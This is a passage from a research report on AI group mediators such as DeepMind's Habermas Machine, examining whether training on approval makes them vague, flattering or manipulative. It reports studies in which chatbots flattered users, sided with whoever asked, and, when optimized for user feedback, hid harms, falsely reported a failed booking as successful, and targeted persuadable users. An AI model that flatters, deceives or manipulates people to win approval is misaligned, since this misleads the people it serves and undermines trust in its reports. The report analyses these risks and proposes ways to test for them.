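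### Ambiguous statements did not win broader support

Dong and colleagues first applied the measure to Pol.is, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They used a 2015 consultation on regulating Uber in Taiwan and three conversations from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate. In each conversation, the platform had sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored a statement's broad support by its approval in the group that liked it less, so a statement with 80 per cent approval in one group and 30 per cent in the other scored 30.

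None of the four conversations showed a stable tendency for more ambiguous statements to score higher, as we would expect if ambiguity helped people agree. In the energy conversation, which had 133 statements with enough votes, more ambiguous statements tended to have less support across the divide. The rank correlation was between −0.14 and −0.30, depending on how many votes the researchers required. They treat this result as suggestive because the other three conversations showed no clear pattern.

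The Habermas Machine's own statements gave a similar result. The researchers scored the ambiguity of 612 winning statements from its virtual citizens' assembly, in which groups across the United Kingdom discussed the same questions, including the minimum wage and the retirement age. In the 203 rounds where at least one member had started on each side of the question, fewer participants strongly agreed with more ambiguous statements, and more of them slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed only modestly.

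Ambiguity seems to have made supporters less favourable without winning over opponents. In the high-street example, the vague formula won under the max-min rule because it raised the two opponents' ratings from 3 to 5. If real opponents don't respond this way, vagueness loses its advantage even under that rule, and it lowers the score under a plain average. An accurate reward model would then learn to give ambiguous statements lower scores. Dong and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may fail because a statement with several possible meanings doesn't reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

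### What the correlations cannot show

These results compare statements that different groups received, and some groups are harder to reconcile than others. Suppose that an easy group would give a concrete statement an average rating of 6 out of 7 and a vague one 5, while a divided group would give the concrete statement 4 and the vague one 4.5. A system that maximizes approval would choose the concrete statement for the easy group and the vague one for the divided group. The vague statement would then have the lower rating, 4.5 against 6, even though the divided group would have rated a concrete statement lower still.

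A fairer comparison would hold the group constant. In each Habermas Machine round, participants rated four candidate statements based on the same opinions, and the public data include all the ratings. Dong and colleagues scored only the winners. Scoring the losing candidates too would show whether members of the same group preferred the vaguer text. But all four candidates had already come first in a simulated election. To learn whether selection itself makes statements vaguer, researchers would need to compare the winners with drafts that no reward model had screened, such as the single drafts in the 2022 experiment.

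The simulated scores could also obscure a real effect. The researchers did not check them against human judgments for the Pol.is or Habermas statements. If the scores match human judgments of ambiguity there about as well as they did for the speech policies, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and support would appear as only about 0.14. Each Pol.is conversation had between 63 and 133 usable statements, which gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.17 to ±0.25. The researchers could therefore have missed a modest benefit from ambiguity in any one conversation, though they are less likely to have missed it in all four.

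A modest correlation between approval and vagueness would have little effect on a small best-of-n system. If both follow bell curves, the most approved of 16 candidates is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean on approval. Its vagueness is then above the mean by an average of 1.8 times the correlation, also in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.1, the selected statement would be less than a fifth of a standard deviation vaguer than a typical draft. The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to judge from these data, because it could produce kinds of vague wording that appear in neither the Pol.is statements nor the Habermas Machine's.

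Michiel Bakker co-led both DeepMind projects and co-wrote the ambiguity study, so the study is not a fully independent check on the mediators.

### How the statements compare with human mediators' work

If seeking approval had made the Habermas Machine's statements empty, readers might have noticed. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, they trained one randomly chosen member to write group statements and paid that person a generous bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members compared the two statements without a critique round and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

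A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They also found them less illogical, better at capturing the majority's perspective, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. These ratings make it unlikely that the machine won by writing bland text. However, its statements were also longer, which may explain some of the extra information.

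The panel rated nine qualities, enough that one or two differences may look significant by luck. The result for clarity and informativeness is much the strongest (p = 0.001, against 0.02 to 0.04 for the other significant results). The panel found no clear difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions, whether they included the minority's view, or whether they were polarizing. The paper's opening summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which the machine scored higher. Its detailed results support a narrower claim, that the machine's text seemed less like one person's opinion.

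The main weakness of this comparison as evidence about vagueness is that both sides were seeking approval, since the human mediators earned money for writing statements that their groups preferred. They were also amateurs, and a professional mediator might have written more precisely. The comparison suggests that the machine handled the task better than the amateurs did, but it does not show how either would have written if the aim had been to describe the group accurately.

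Outside raters may also mistake concrete-sounding text for text with a settled meaning, as the language models did in Dong and colleagues' misleading examples. Tessler and colleagues did not ask the panel to apply the statements to particular cases.

### Whether the text would suit any group

A mediator could also win approval with text so general that almost anyone would accept it. The exclusion test by Bakker and colleagues counts against this, because members agreed less with statements written without their opinions. Their agreement was 0.47 points lower, with a plausible range of 0.21 to 0.73, so the statements depended on the particular opinions the system had received. Quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points, which could easily have arisen by chance.

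The size of the gap in agreement is harder to interpret. Vague wording would narrow it, but the gap would also narrow for a very specific statement, because an excluded member often shares a view with someone whose opinion the system used. The test also has no benchmark, such as the gap that a deliberately precise statement would produce. It rules out entirely generic text, but a statement can address this particular group's concerns without reaching a definite conclusion.

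Two other results from the same study are slight evidence that the statements were not vague. The system's advantage over its rivals was greatest at the top of the agreement scale, whereas Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements drew fewer strong endorsements and more lukewarm ones. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the advantage at the top could also have arisen because their participants were fairly similar and agreed with most statements anyway, which left room for improvement only there.

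They also compared the statements with opinions that group members had written themselves. Participants preferred their favourite machine-written statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65 per cent of the time. If the machine's main advantage were avoiding controversy, its lead should have been much larger on divisive questions. Participants preferred the machine's statement 66 per cent of the time on the more divisive questions and 63 per cent on the less divisive ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

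### When vagueness is legitimate

Some ambiguity is useful, and a mediator that always removed it would serve some groups badly. Dong and colleagues note that flexible wording lets a law adapt to technologies its drafters could not foresee, and lets people who share a goal postpone their disagreement about how to reach it. Ambiguity can also do harm. American courts may strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. In Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty, which failed by about a percentage point, the wording left doubt about what a Yes vote would have authorized. Canada later passed a law that lets its House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough.

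The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people settle a practical question without settling the principles behind it. A shopkeeper might support closing the high street at weekends because it would bring in customers, and a doctor because it would reduce pollution. Such an agreement would have a low ambiguity score because the decision is exact, even if people's reasons differ. A mediator can often use this kind of agreement to find common ground without being vague about what should happen.

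Sunstein also describes the reverse kind of agreement, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Constitutions contain many of these. Almost everyone can endorse freedom of speech, for example, and courts then decide whether it protects a particular demonstration or advertisement. This works because courts have recognized authority to settle the cases the text leaves open. An AI mediator's statement usually has no such institution to settle disputes about what it requires.

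Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that lets each side claim a different meaning. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which largely ended three decades of conflict in Northern Ireland, committed the parties to use their influence to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. It left unclear whether the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had to start disarming before Sinn Féin, the party linked to it, could join the new government. Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, insisted that the IRA did have to, and Sinn Féin disagreed. Clearer wording might have prevented any agreement. But the dispute soon returned, and in February 2000 the British government suspended the new administration about ten weeks after it took office. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005.

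The negotiators in Belfast knew that the question was open and that they would have to face it again. Participants in a Habermas Machine session may not realize that a question is still open, because they never communicate with one another and each may assume that the others understand the statement in the same way. If three members take a call for "fairer" sentencing to mean shorter sentences and two take it to mean longer ones, all five can endorse it without discovering that they disagree.

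Whether a vague statement is faithful therefore depends on what the participants wrote. One winning statement from the virtual citizens' assembly called for fewer prison sentences and for keeping prison as a last resort for people who are "a danger to society", but did not define who these people are. If the participants had only a general wish to imprison fewer people, the phrase represents them accurately, and more exact wording would attribute to them a view they had not expressed. But if some had argued that burglars belong in prison and others had disagreed, the phrase would conceal a disagreement that was present in the opinions given to the mediator.

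In that second situation, the mediator could report that the group wants fewer people in prison but disagrees about burglars. Tessler and colleagues stress that a group statement can reflect a range of opinions rather than a single view. Participants who know where the others stand can decide for themselves whether to leave the question open.

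## Does it lead the mediator to flatter participants?

Training on human approval has made some chatbots more sycophantic, but there is little direct evidence about whether it does the same to AI mediators. Nearly all measurements of sycophancy come from general assistants, which answer one user at a time. Neither DeepMind team measured flattery. The case that mediators flatter participants therefore depends on how well the findings about assistants apply when a whole group reads the same text.

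### How approval training produces flattery

The usual explanation is that people who rate a chatbot's answers tend to favour those that match their own views, so a reward model trained on the ratings learns to score agreement highly, and optimizing the chatbot for that score makes it agree more often. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) gave an early version of this account and described assistants that dropped correct answers to match a user's opinion or repeated a user's mistakes.

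Developers' training data support the first step. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the answers that raters preferred with those they rejected. Across 1,445 requests for advice, 38 per cent of the preferred answers offered emotional validation, such as telling users they were right to feel as they did, against 33 per cent of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from a dataset for training assistants to be helpful and harmless, 47 per cent of the preferred answers hedged instead of giving clear guidance, against 41 per cent of the rejected ones. Raters showed no clear preference for answers that accepted the user's framing of a problem without question.

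These differences are small, but optimization can magnify them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens, both for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and for best-of-n selection, the method that the DeepMind mediators use. For best-of-n, their result is

$$\text{change in the share of sycophantic texts} = n \times \mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\ U^{\,n-1}\right)$$

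Here $g$ is 1 for a sycophantic text and 0 for any other, and $U$ is the share of the generator's texts that score no higher than the given text. The covariance is positive when sycophantic texts tend to have large values of $U^{n-1}$. In a batch of 16, $U^{n-1}$ is close to zero except near the top of the ranking, so the covariance depends almost entirely on which texts rank there.

Suppose one draft in ten is flattering. If those drafts are spread evenly through the whole ranking, 10 per cent of the selected drafts will be flattering. That share rises to 20 per cent if they are spread evenly over the top half, and to 49 per cent if they are spread evenly over the top fifth.

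The share can rise even when flattery usually lowers a draft's score. Suppose three in ten of the flattering drafts land in the top tenth of the ranking and the rest in the bottom half. Flattering drafts then rank slightly below average, yet the system chooses one 24 per cent of the time. A mediator might produce this pattern if praise for the whole group scored very well and praise for one side scored badly.

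Across several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that the optimized model's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before training.

That remedy would be hard to apply to a mediator. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, but most of the questions mediators handle, such as whether to lower the voting age, have no correct answer. A mediator's reward model is also meant to predict agreement with the opinion a participant wrote, so penalizing agreement would count against statements that fit the participant's view as much as those that flatter the participant.

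### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a sycophantic model by mistake in April 2025, and its own tests did not stop the release. The company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

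OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) described the training in more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data.

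Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment, and neither account reports a test of the thumbs signal on its own, so the episode is consistent with the three-step explanation but doesn't prove it.

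Before launch, automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

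The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would change how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

The trial with users could not have reliably revealed the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. An evaluation of a mediator that measures only endorsement has the same weakness.

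A second signal that does not depend on approval could act as a check, as OpenAI's primary signal had done. The nearest equivalent in the DeepMind mediators is the quality rating, though it may partly reflect agreement. Bakker and colleagues warn that if it does, confident or authoritative people could gain more influence over the group statement, which could worsen existing power imbalances.

### Siding with whoever is asking

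Mediating is more like judging a quarrel than answering factual questions, and Cheng and colleagues tested whether chatbots judge quarrels consistently. They built on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that people want others to accept. They call a model socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much, by affirming the user or not challenging them.

The researchers took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had judged that the poster was not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. They then gave a model the two versions in separate conversations and asked for a one-word verdict on the narrator. A model with a consistent standard would clear the original poster and fault the other party. The researchers counted a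 model as morally sycophantic if it cleared both narrators.

On average, the 11 models cleared both parties in 48 per cent of conflicts. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5, 40 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for the smallest Llama model. When the models could answer at length, they validated both parties in 60 per cent of conflicts and accepted both framings in 76 per cent.

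The score does not show why a model clears both sides. A model that cleared 70 per cent of narrators at random would clear both sides in about 49 per cent of conflicts, without adjusting its view to the person asking. The test therefore cannot distinguish a lenient mediator from an ingratiating one, although the lenient one might still describe a group's disagreement accurately.

The rewritten stories are another weakness. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, checked the pairs and found that 52 per cent of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If a rewritten story omits the worst thing a person did, clearing that person may be reasonable. Using only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before answering, cleared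 both parties in 49 per cent of conflicts, compared with 66 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

The pattern persists in models from 2026, though it varies by model and by how people access the model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test by submitting 1,000 of the paired stories to four models, through both the developers' programming interface and the public websites. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties, with the website results averaged over three runs.

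| Model | Programming interface | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The three American companies' chatbots gave more two-sided verdicts on their websites than through their programming interfaces, while DeepSeek's gave far fewer on its website. Klem and Peters suspect that companies give their public chatbots extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but they could not identify the cause with their study design. Developers who build a mediator by prompting a chatbot also add their own instructions, so a low score for the underlying model would not guarantee an impartial mediator.

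Open praise seems to have declined more clearly between two generations of OpenAI models. Klem and Peters summarize an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, who ran 20-turn conversations with simulated users and rated the intensity of praise and flattery on a scale with a maximum of 3. Through the API, GPT-4o averaged 1.98 and GPT-5 averaged 0.77. Yet GPT-5 still cleared both parties in more than a fifth of Cheng and colleagues' conflicts. Removing compliments from a mediator's text may therefore leave other kinds of sycophancy in place.

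The verdict test is also more trustworthy than the measures of validation, hedging and framing, because it needs no judgement about tone. For those other measures, both teams used GPT-4o to grade the answers. Cheng and colleagues reported good agreement between GPT-4o and their human annotators, but Klem and Peters found much weaker agreement. Where their two annotators agreed, they found uncritical acceptance of the user's framing in 30 per cent of answers, while GPT-4o flagged it in 52 per cent. GPT-4o may therefore have overstated how often models do this.

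### What one shared statement allows

A group statement limits flattery because both sides would see any praise of one side. The 2022 system also wrote in the group's own voice, with openings such as "We believe", so a compliment would have sounded like the group praising itself. Both points are inferred from the format, since neither DeepMind team compared shared statements with private ones in an experiment.

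A shared text can still please people by treating everyone's reasons with respect, whatever it concludes. The speed-limit statement from the 2022 study may be an example. It dropped one participant's proposal to lower the limits, but its call for public education mentioned fuel efficiency and pollution, two of the reasons the participant had given. The participant might have felt heard by the group or noticed that the group had rejected the proposal.

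A mediator can accurately acknowledge someone's reasons without flattering them. People often accept a decision more readily when they can see that others considered their case, and a faithful statement should include the minority's reasons anyway. The mediator flatters participants when it gives a reason more weight than the group did, or implies that a rejected argument shaped the outcome. It could also lean towards the majority, and would lose little approval by doing so when only one or two people object.

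Flattery would be easiest in a group that agrees. Suppose five residents all believe that burglary is rising in their town when it is falling. A statement that treats the rise as a fact would please all of them. Shapira and colleagues analysed a similar case, in which one user, rather than a whole group, holds the false belief. A faithful mediator could write that the residents believe burglary is rising, without endorsing the claim. Bakker and colleagues did not train their model for factual accuracy and warn that its statements could contain false information, though their own review suggested they were broadly accurate.

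One remedy that Cheng and colleagues tried gives indirect evidence about the group setting. They rewrote users' stories in the third person, so that the model read about a dispute instead of advising one of the parties. A mediator reads participants' opinions from a similar distance. With the rewritten stories, GPT-4o validated both sides in 29 per cent of conflicts, down from 69 per cent, and the largest Llama model did so in 4 per cent, down from 57. But the verdicts hardly changed. GPT-4o cleared both parties in 35 per cent of conflicts instead of 40, and the Llama model in 68 per cent instead of 67. Distance from the user seems to reduce soothing language much more than it improves consistency.

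The researchers also found that GPT-4o challenged users' assumptions more often when asked to write two opposing perspectives on a user's problem. The opposing opinions a mediator receives from a divided group might have a similar effect, but a like-minded group would not provide them. Telling models to be less validating where appropriate was unreliable, because they tended to apply the instruction to nearly every answer or almost none.

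The 2022 ratings cannot show whether participants responded to flattery, and Bakker and colleagues say they do not know exactly why people preferred their model's statements. In their exclusion test, people agreed less with statements written without their opinions, which is evidence against generic pleasantness as the whole explanation. But flattery tailored to the participants would have produced the same drop, because a statement written without someone's opinion can neither fit that person's view nor flatter the reasons they gave.

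Researchers could test for flattery by comparing two versions of a mediator's statement that take the same position, one of which adds approving references to each participant's reasons. Both participants and outsiders would rate the two versions. If participants endorsed the approving version more but outsiders judged it no more accurate, flattery would be the likely cause. This test would not require training a new model.

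### Private conversations remove the constraint

A mediator that talks to each party separately can tell each one something different. The Habermas Machine collects participants' opinions privately but shows the whole group the same statements. The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* talks with each party separately before they negotiate, so neither party sees what it tells the other.

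A mediator trained for approval has more incentive to flatter participants when it writes to each of them privately than when they all read the same message. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, disagree about a fence. A message that Ana is right would get a 7 from Ana and a 2 from Ben, and a message that Ben is right would get the reverse. A message that both have a point would get a 5 from each. If both must read the same message, the balanced one scores 10 in total, while either one-sided message scores 9. If each receives a private message, the mediator can score 14 by telling Ana that she is right and Ben that he is right.

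In general, if $r_i(s)$ is the approval that person $i$ gives to text $s$, then

$$\max_{s} \sum_i r_i(s) \ \le\ \sum_i \max_{s_i} r_i(s_i)$$

The left side is the best total for one shared text, and the right side is the best total with a separate text $s_i$ for each person. Private messages can always match the shared total, since the mediator could send everyone the same text, and they can usually exceed it when people disagree. The difference between the two totals, 4 points for Ana and Ben, is the reward for saying different things to different people.

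A mediator can earn some of that reward legitimately, by explaining the same proposal in terms that suit each person. The two-sided test in ELEPHANT illustrates a less legitimate way. Each party described the conflict separately, and the model told both that they had done nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues point to other experiments in which people whose actions a chatbot had validated became less willing to take responsibility or apologize. If preparatory talks with a mediator had the same effect, both parties would arrive at the mediation less ready to compromise, even though each had liked the talk.

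Private meetings would let an approval-seeking system flatter each party, but human mediators often use them to challenge people. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. Thirteen said they sometimes speak with each side separately. They use these meetings to ask hard questions that could humiliate someone in front of an opponent, such as whether a party could pay the sum under discussion. One mediator said that privacy lets people speak without "saving face" or appearing to admit something to a person they distrust.

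Professional mediators also have reasons to please people. They cannot impose a settlement, so they depend on the parties' trust, and a client who feels attacked may leave. But many of those interviewed judged their success by whether the parties could hold a civil conversation afterwards, and flattering a party in private could make that harder. Garcia Ayala and colleagues add that an AI agent would have to prioritize somebody's values, whether those of the lead mediator, the parties, the host institution or the paying client. If only the client's rating counted, the system would have an incentive to flatter the client to the other party's disadvantage.

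How far the ELEPHANT results apply to private mediation is uncertain, because the models in that test were not told that another party had described the same conflict. A mediator that has heard both sides has the information to notice a contradiction, and its developers could instruct it to give both parties the same assessment. ELEPHANT does not address whether it would do so after being trained on each party's approval. An evaluator could test this by giving a mediator the two sides of a conflict in separate private chats and comparing what it told each party about who was at fault.

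## Does it reward changing participants' minds?

Training a mediator to maximize endorsement rewards it for changing people's minds as well as for describing their views, because the reward depends only on how people rate a statement after reading it. Participants in Habermas Machine sessions changed their minds more often towards the majority than away from it. The experiments do not show whether training for approval caused any of these changes. When researchers have optimized language models more strongly for people's reactions, the models have usually become more persuasive or manipulative, and often less accurate.

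### How the training credits persuasion

As explained earlier, the reward model uses the opinion a person wrote beforehand to predict how they will rate a statement after reading it. Let $v_0$ be the person's view when they wrote, $v_1$ their view after reading statement $s$, and $a(v, s)$ how much someone with view $v$ agrees with $s$. The rating is then

$$a(v_1, s) = a(v_0, s) + \left[a(v_1, s) - a(v_0, s)\right]$$

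The first term is how well the statement fits the person's original opinion. The term in brackets is the extra agreement from any change of mind. The reward model learns to predict the total from the original opinion, and its data doesn't separate the two parts.

Suppose a resident's view on closing the high street to cars is 2 on a scale from 0 (open all week) to 10 (closed all week), and she rates any statement at 7 minus its distance from her view. She gives a plain statement at 4 a rating of 5. She would give a second statement, at 6, only a 3 if her view stayed at 2, but its arguments move her to 4.5, so she gives it 5.5. A reward model trained on such ratings would score the second statement higher for people who write opinions like hers, although the first is closer to what she wrote.

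Weak persuasion would rarely have this effect. If a text closes a share $k$ of the distance $d between the reader's view and its position, $(1-k)d$ remains, and the text beats a plain statement at distance $e$ only when $(1-k)d < e$. The text in the example closed more than 60 per cent of the distance. If it had closed only 10 per cent, it would have lost to any plain statement less than 3.6 points from her view. A mediator with weak arguments usually gains more by moving the statement towards the reader.

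Habermas Machine participants rank their four statements only after reading them all, which also limits the incentive to change their minds. If one statement persuades a reader that weekend closures would help the shops, she will also think better of the other statements that propose weekend closures. The reward model is trained only on how the statements compare with each other, so it cannot easily learn which one persuaded her. It can still learn that people who start out opposed to weekend closures often end up accepting them, and the mediator would then propose closures to such people.

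Persuasion can accumulate over further rounds. A Habermas Machine participant reads about eight statements on each question. If each closed a tenth of the remaining distance to a common position, together they would close 57 per cent of the original distance. People also write their critiques after reading the first batch, so if the first batch changed their views, the mediator treats the changed views as part of the group's opinion.

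The existing training does not reward planning across rounds. The reward model scores each batch by how people will rank it at that moment, so a first statement earns nothing for making readers easier to satisfy later. That would change if developers rewarded a mediator for agreement in the group's positions at the end of a session. Every earlier text that had moved people would then share in the reward, including texts they had disliked. The easiest way to score well would often be to persuade the minority, because in a group split four to one, only one person has to change their mind for everyone to agree with the majority, while four would have to change theirs to agree with the minority.

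### Participants' views converged

Participants recorded their positions before and after each session. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members who agreed and disagreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". A group of five split three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100.

In the three main sets of sessions, group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points, or about 8 on average. When one member of a five-person group switches from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

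Participants also said they had moved closer to the group's opinion in 30.1 per cent of rounds, had not changed their view in 60.3 per cent and had moved in some other direction in 4.6 per cent. Yet in 66.6 per cent of rounds they chose the final group statement, over their own original opinion, as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least 27 per cent of rounds, participants reported no change but preferred the group's wording to their own. Some may have felt that the mediator had put their view better than they had, which would suggest that the statement fitted their views well, while others may have changed their minds without noticing.

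The more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected other members' initial views. Tessler and colleagues infer that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. But people may instead have endorsed the statement because they had already moved towards it, which is the pattern from which a reward model would learn to favour persuasion. Or some people may be more open to others' views, and so both endorse more and move more.

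To check whether people had only been responding to one another's opinions, the team had another 372 participants, in 75 groups, read and rate each other's opinions without a mediator. Group agreement did not change significantly (−0.5 points, p = 0.64), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0058).

But the two conditions differed in more than the mediator's text. The unmediated groups had no critique round, so they spent less effort on each question. They also never saw a text presented as the group's view, and people may conform to what they believe their group thinks even when the arguments don't convince them.

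Human mediators seem to have had a similar effect. An exploratory analysis of the experiment comparing them with the AI found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement won. Tessler and colleagues suggest that private mediation itself may be responsible, rather than anything peculiar to the AI. That experiment had no critique round either, so the lack of critiques is a less likely explanation for the unmediated groups' lack of movement. But participants in those rounds had also read the AI's losing statement, and the human mediators were seeking approval too. The result is therefore evidence against the AI having a special power to persuade, but it cannot show what a mediator not seeking approval would do.

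### Majorities grew more often than minorities

Members began on different sides in about 77 per cent of the main rounds (803 of 1,047). The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the set of sessions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Tessler and colleagues take the minority's growth as evidence that the statements did not merely flatter the majority. Overall, though, participants' ratings moved towards the majority's side.

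An approval-seeking mediator could produce this asymmetry, because a statement near the majority's view already satisfies most of the group and gains more approval if it wins over the rest. Ordinary deliberation could also produce it, because a majority has more members to supply reasons, and a participant who learns that most of the group disagrees with her may sensibly become less sure of her view.

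The virtual citizens' assembly gives a different kind of evidence because every group discussed the same nine questions. The 200 participants, chosen to represent the UK population, met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. They heard no expert witnesses. If each group had only drifted towards its own majority, groups with different majorities would have moved in different directions. Instead, an exploratory analysis found some evidence of a common shift on five of the nine questions:

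| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum (p < 0.001) and marginal for the other three. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings could have arisen by chance.

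Four of the five shifts were toward positions usually associated with the left in British politics, and the one on national pride was not. A left-leaning bias in the underlying language model could produce this pattern. It could also arise because people who think about a question for longer tend to find the same arguments persuasive, whoever presents them. The assembly had no unmediated groups for comparison, so its before-and-after figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

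### What the tests for slant can detect

Tessler and colleagues tested for a tilt by measuring where each opinion and group statement stood on its question. They used a sentence encoder, a program that turns text into a list of numbers (here 768) so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question they encoded a sentence in favour, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes," and its opposite. They then placed each text along the line between the two.

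They then calculated how often the statements shown to a group fell on one side of its members' median opinion. If slanted statements were persuading people, groups shown more statements leaning one way should have moved further that way. In the main sessions, the share of statements leaning towards the majority did not predict movement towards the majority (b = 0.058, p = 0.37). In the citizens' assembly, the share leaning towards agreement did not predict how many people moved towards agreement (b = 0.11, p = 0.152).

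The team conclude from the first test that the content of the statements changed people's minds, rather than mere exposure to the majority's view. They take the second as evidence that bias in the language model did not drive the assembly's common shifts. Looking back at the study, Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe the result more cautiously as no statistical relationship, and recommend developing such measures to monitor mediators over time.

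Both estimates are imprecise. With standard errors of 0.07, the data are compatible with coefficients from about −0.08 to 0.20 in the first test and −0.03 to 0.25 in the second. If the second coefficient relates plain fractions, as its description suggests, the upper end would mean that the share of people moving towards agreement was 25 percentage points higher in a group where every statement leaned towards agreement than in a group where none did. For comparison, the whole shift on asylum was 12 points.

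The position scores are noisy. Scores for participants' own opinions explained 41 per cent of the variation in the stances they had reported. If the scores for group statements are similarly rough, they would make a real relationship look weaker. The tests could also miss a mediator that leaned the same way in nearly every group, because there would be little variation to compare with people's changes in position.

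Persuasive framing is a larger gap in the slant tests, because it need not change a statement's position. The encoder splits each text into a position and a remainder, and the tests use only the position. Suppose two statements both call for better enforcement of existing speed limits, but one mentions children killed near schools and the other mentions the cost of policing. They could have the same position score, yet the first might leave readers much more willing to accept lower limits.

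A mediator could even pass these tests by persuading participants. If it talked both sides into a middle position, the group's views would converge, and the mediator's statements would be close to the median opinion and show no slant.

A direct test would again compare selected statements with unselected drafts, but each group would read only one kind, and researchers would measure how far people's positions moved. The main sessions cannot provide this comparison if participants read statements from several versions of the system side by side, as they did in the session that *habermas machine* describes. Varying the arguments while keeping a statement's position the same would show how much the framing contributes.

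### Training that pays for changing the user

Researchers have studied the incentive more directly in chatbots trained on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an influential early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had other language models play the users of a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and repeatedly trained it on conversations those users had rated especially good or bad.

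In one setting, the simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and users chose the harmful action far more often. This is a two-step version of the incentive a mediator would have if it were trained on final agreement, because the chatbot's first message is rewarded through its effect on a later rating.

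Removing the worst examples from the training data did not always help. In another setting, a chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying but began discouraging people from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. A mediator's developers could face the same problem if they screened its statements for false claims but not for one-sided arguments.

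Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and treat everyone else normally. A mediator has each participant's written opinion, which might show who is open to persuasion, but it could single that person out only in private conversations. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that one-on-one coaching before a deliberation adds risks of manipulation because it builds rapport.

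These results are evidence of what such training can produce, but weak evidence of how often it happens. The researchers designed situations in which harmful behaviour would earn better ratings, and they call the smoking scenario's feedback unrealistic. Their main method also changed the chatbot repeatedly, whereas the DeepMind mediators choose among a limited number of finished drafts. In preliminary experiments, however, Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour with a variant of expert iteration, a simpler method in which a model trains on its own best-scoring outputs. This is closer to how the DeepMind generators learned, although they learned from quality ratings.

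### What happens to accuracy

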